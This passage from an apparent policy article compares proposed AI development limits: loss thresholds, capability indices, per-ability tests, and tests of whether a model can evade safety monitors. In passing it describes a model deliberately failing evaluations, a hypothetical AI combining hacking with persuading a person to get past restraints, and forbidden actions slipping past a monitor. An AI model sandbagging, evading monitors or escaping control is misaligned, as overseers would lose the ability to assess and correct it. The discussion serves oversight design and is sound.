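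Kaplan's other objections concern what companies would do once a limit existed. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports his argument that changes in training could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, so companies would give up almost nothing by evading the limit. A developer might, for example, leave material resembling the test out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards. Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, but a limit would make them want low scores.

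Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of giving models the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a loss limit could make models less safe at the same level of ability. But this is a prediction about how companies would respond, and they already have strong commercial reasons to use as much reinforcement learning as they can.

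Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have independent auditors work inside AI companies, since outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing related figures, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

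Anthropic already used a general capability index in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Such an index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But like any average, it can hide a jump in hacking ability, so the test of whether a model can evade monitors matters more to Kaplan's case than the index.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. According to Kaplan's summary, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", not loss alone. Both companies also want to slow down if people can't monitor what models are doing. 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) reports that Anthropic has talked with OpenAI about the pace of development. Lorica (2026) largely sides with Kaplan in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, a response published two days after Kaplan's. Lorica thinks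 that AI's share of the work of developing new models, and progress in monitoring them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

### What each kind of limit misses

A limit on loss has the advantage that developers could know before paying for training whether a planned model would cross it. They can forecast a large model's loss from smaller training runs, as Kaplan himself helped to show in 2020. They can test for hacking or weapons capabilities only once a model exists. A model might also fail such a test on purpose, but deliberately doing badly would presumably be harder during pretraining, which adjusts the model whenever it predicts badly.

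Kaplan describes loss as a "lower bound" on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. In his data, the weakest model at a loss of about 0.90 scored 127, while the one at 0.876 scored 137. Better pretraining appears to guarantee a minimum level of general ability, and later training can add a great deal to it. A sharp fall in loss is therefore a good reason to test a model more closely, but models with high loss still need testing. Used this way, perplexity would resemble the European compute threshold, which is used to select models for scrutiny, while a separate list covers the dangers.

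Separate thresholds are better at catching an AI with one outstanding ability, but they can miss dangerous combinations. Two invented AIs, with scores out of ten, illustrate this.

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Total | Limit of 8 on each ability | Limit of 13 on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | 9 | 3 | 12 | stopped | allowed |
| Generalist | 7 | 7 | 14 | allowed | stopped |

If hacking alone is enough to get past the restraints, the limit on the total lets through the more dangerous AI. But if getting past them takes fairly good hacking and some help from a person the AI has persuaded, the generalist can succeed without crossing either separate limit, because no limit covers the combination. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right. This partly addresses the problem because research draws on many abilities at once. To catch other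 combinations, they would need similar tests of whole tasks, such as escaping a guarded network.

Developers could apply both kinds of limit and stop any model that crosses either. This would catch both a model that is strong only at hacking and one that is strong across many tasks, but it would cause more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one. Companies that often had to stop for no good reason would press for looser limits, and a company that wanted to continue could dispute each test separately. A single number leaves less to dispute once everyone has accepted it, although OpenAI hasn't yet suggested where to set it.

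Using several thresholds also requires a good test for each one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments, and many such commitments take effect only when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned that evaluations were not on track to be accurate enough to determine when a model has reached that level. An inaccurate test can be worse than no test if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

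Unlike perplexity or a list of abilities, a test of whether a model can evade monitors has the advantage of taking the overseers into account. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 forbidden actions past a monitor, and the company then improves the monitor until only 2 get through. The model's loss and hacking score are unchanged, but the capability gap has narrowed, and the company could proceed under a limit on evasion. However, the result applies only to that monitor and those actions, so the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the monitor.

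Any of these limits can also come too late if it applies only when a company releases a model. The lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve represents a system the company was already using internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training such a model before using it for AI research, which would give overseers some time to test it first.
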